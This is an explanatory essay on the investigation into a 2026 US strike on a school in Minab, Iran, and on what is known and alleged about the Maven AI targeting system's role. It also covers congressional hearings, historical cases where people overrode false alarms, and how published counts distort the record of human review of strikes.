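The official findings remain unpublished, so almost everything about the investigation comes from unnamed officials. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported in March that the military had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault. KEYT carried a CNN report that an independent team gave its findings to Central Command in April. An official blamed the later delay on the need to examine years of failures across several layers of the military. That explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the silence about basic facts. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school's site had been hit.

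In May Admiral Cooper testified that his staff had reviewed 39 reported incidents and matched only the one in Minab to a US strike. He did not accept responsibility for the strike and said the school was on an active Revolutionary Guard base. In July Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported a new demand from Congress for the results of the Pentagon's inquiry. The Pentagon had still not published them on October 23, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which also reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

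US forces were using Maven in the campaign that hit the school, but the claim that Maven recommended the school is only an allegation, which EconoTimes attributes to Bloomberg. Klare refers to an AI-generated target list but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people.

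These claims can be reconciled. Suppose Maven took the old record from a database and ranked the building as part of the base. The original mistake would be human, because nobody had updated the record. But the software would have helped turn an outdated entry into a recommendation, and the ranking could have made the entry look more reliable than it was. Confirming whether this happened would require the system's logs.

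David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. His opinion is consistent with what Cooper has said about the whole campaign. If Petraeus is right, the school's record passed through a human approval gate.

The officer at that gate may also have had less help than officers in earlier wars. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Trump administration ended a program in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the program's policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the past year. They cannot prove that the policies would have done so at Minab, but such a program was meant to discover that a "military" building had become a school.

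Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible use of AI because software can compare thousands of old records with recent images and flag the records that no longer match.

### The September hearing

Witnesses at a September 16 hearing warned about the speed of AI-assisted targeting. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House human rights body, appears to have hosted the hearing, and its notice is titled *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics center and an institute for innovative governance. The record also includes the +972 report on Lavender and a New York Times article on the drone strike in Zaporizhzhia.

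No Pentagon official or serving commander was on the witness list, so the hearing added arguments about speed but could not settle how long American officers take over each approval. The people who could answer that have told Congress about the number of targets and the time saved. A hearing would be more useful if members asked them for the median review time, the share of nominations that officers rejected, and what happened when a record was out of date.

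### Attacks that people stopped

People have also correctly rejected computer warnings. On November 9, 1979, computers at the North American air defense headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on clouds as missile exhaust.

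Human judgment can also save someone whom a machine has correctly identified as helping the enemy. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, recalls in *Army of None* (2018) how a girl of about five or six circled an American sniper team in Afghanistan while apparently reporting its position to the Taliban. Scharre thinks the law of war may have allowed the team to shoot her, but nobody suggested it. A weapon designed to attack anyone helping the enemy might have fired on her.

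These cases strongly support keeping a person in the decision, but they are weaker evidence about a busy targeting cell. The American officers in 1979 and Petrov each had one alarm to consider, a second source to compare it with, and good reason to hope it was false. An officer who reviews 60 targets in a shift may have no second source and may work for a commander who wants more strikes. The people who approved the use of force in the Gulf in 1988 and in Kabul had some of the same disadvantages.

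The public hears about very few conventional strikes that somebody stopped. A stopped strike leaves no damage for journalists to report, and any record is usually classified. Armed forces also have reason to hide what makes them hold fire, since an enemy could exploit it. Israel's military has released videos of crews calling off attacks when civilians appeared, but it chose which ones to show.

Published cases therefore make human review look worse than it is. Suppose two headquarters each receive 1,000 target nominations. At the first, 30 are wrong and the reviewers stop 27 of them. At the second, three are wrong and the reviewers stop none. Journalists could find three mistaken strikes at each and conclude that the reviewers were equally bad, although the first headquarters' reviewers caught 90 percent of the mistakes.

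Counts of mistaken strikes can be too low as well. After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon at first insisted that it had hit a threat, and it admitted the mistake only after journalists had reconstructed Ahmadi's day. In a remote village, or in a country that reporters cannot enter, the military might record the same mistake as a success. Cooper's one confirmed match out of 39 incidents can't be used to estimate the error rate among 13,000 targets, because his staff looked only at incidents that someone had already reported.

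The department could correct much of this without revealing any target. For each campaign, it could publish the number of nominations, the number reviewers refused, their main reasons, and the number of approved strikes that later proved mistaken. Senator Kelly's proposed incident record would collect part of this information.
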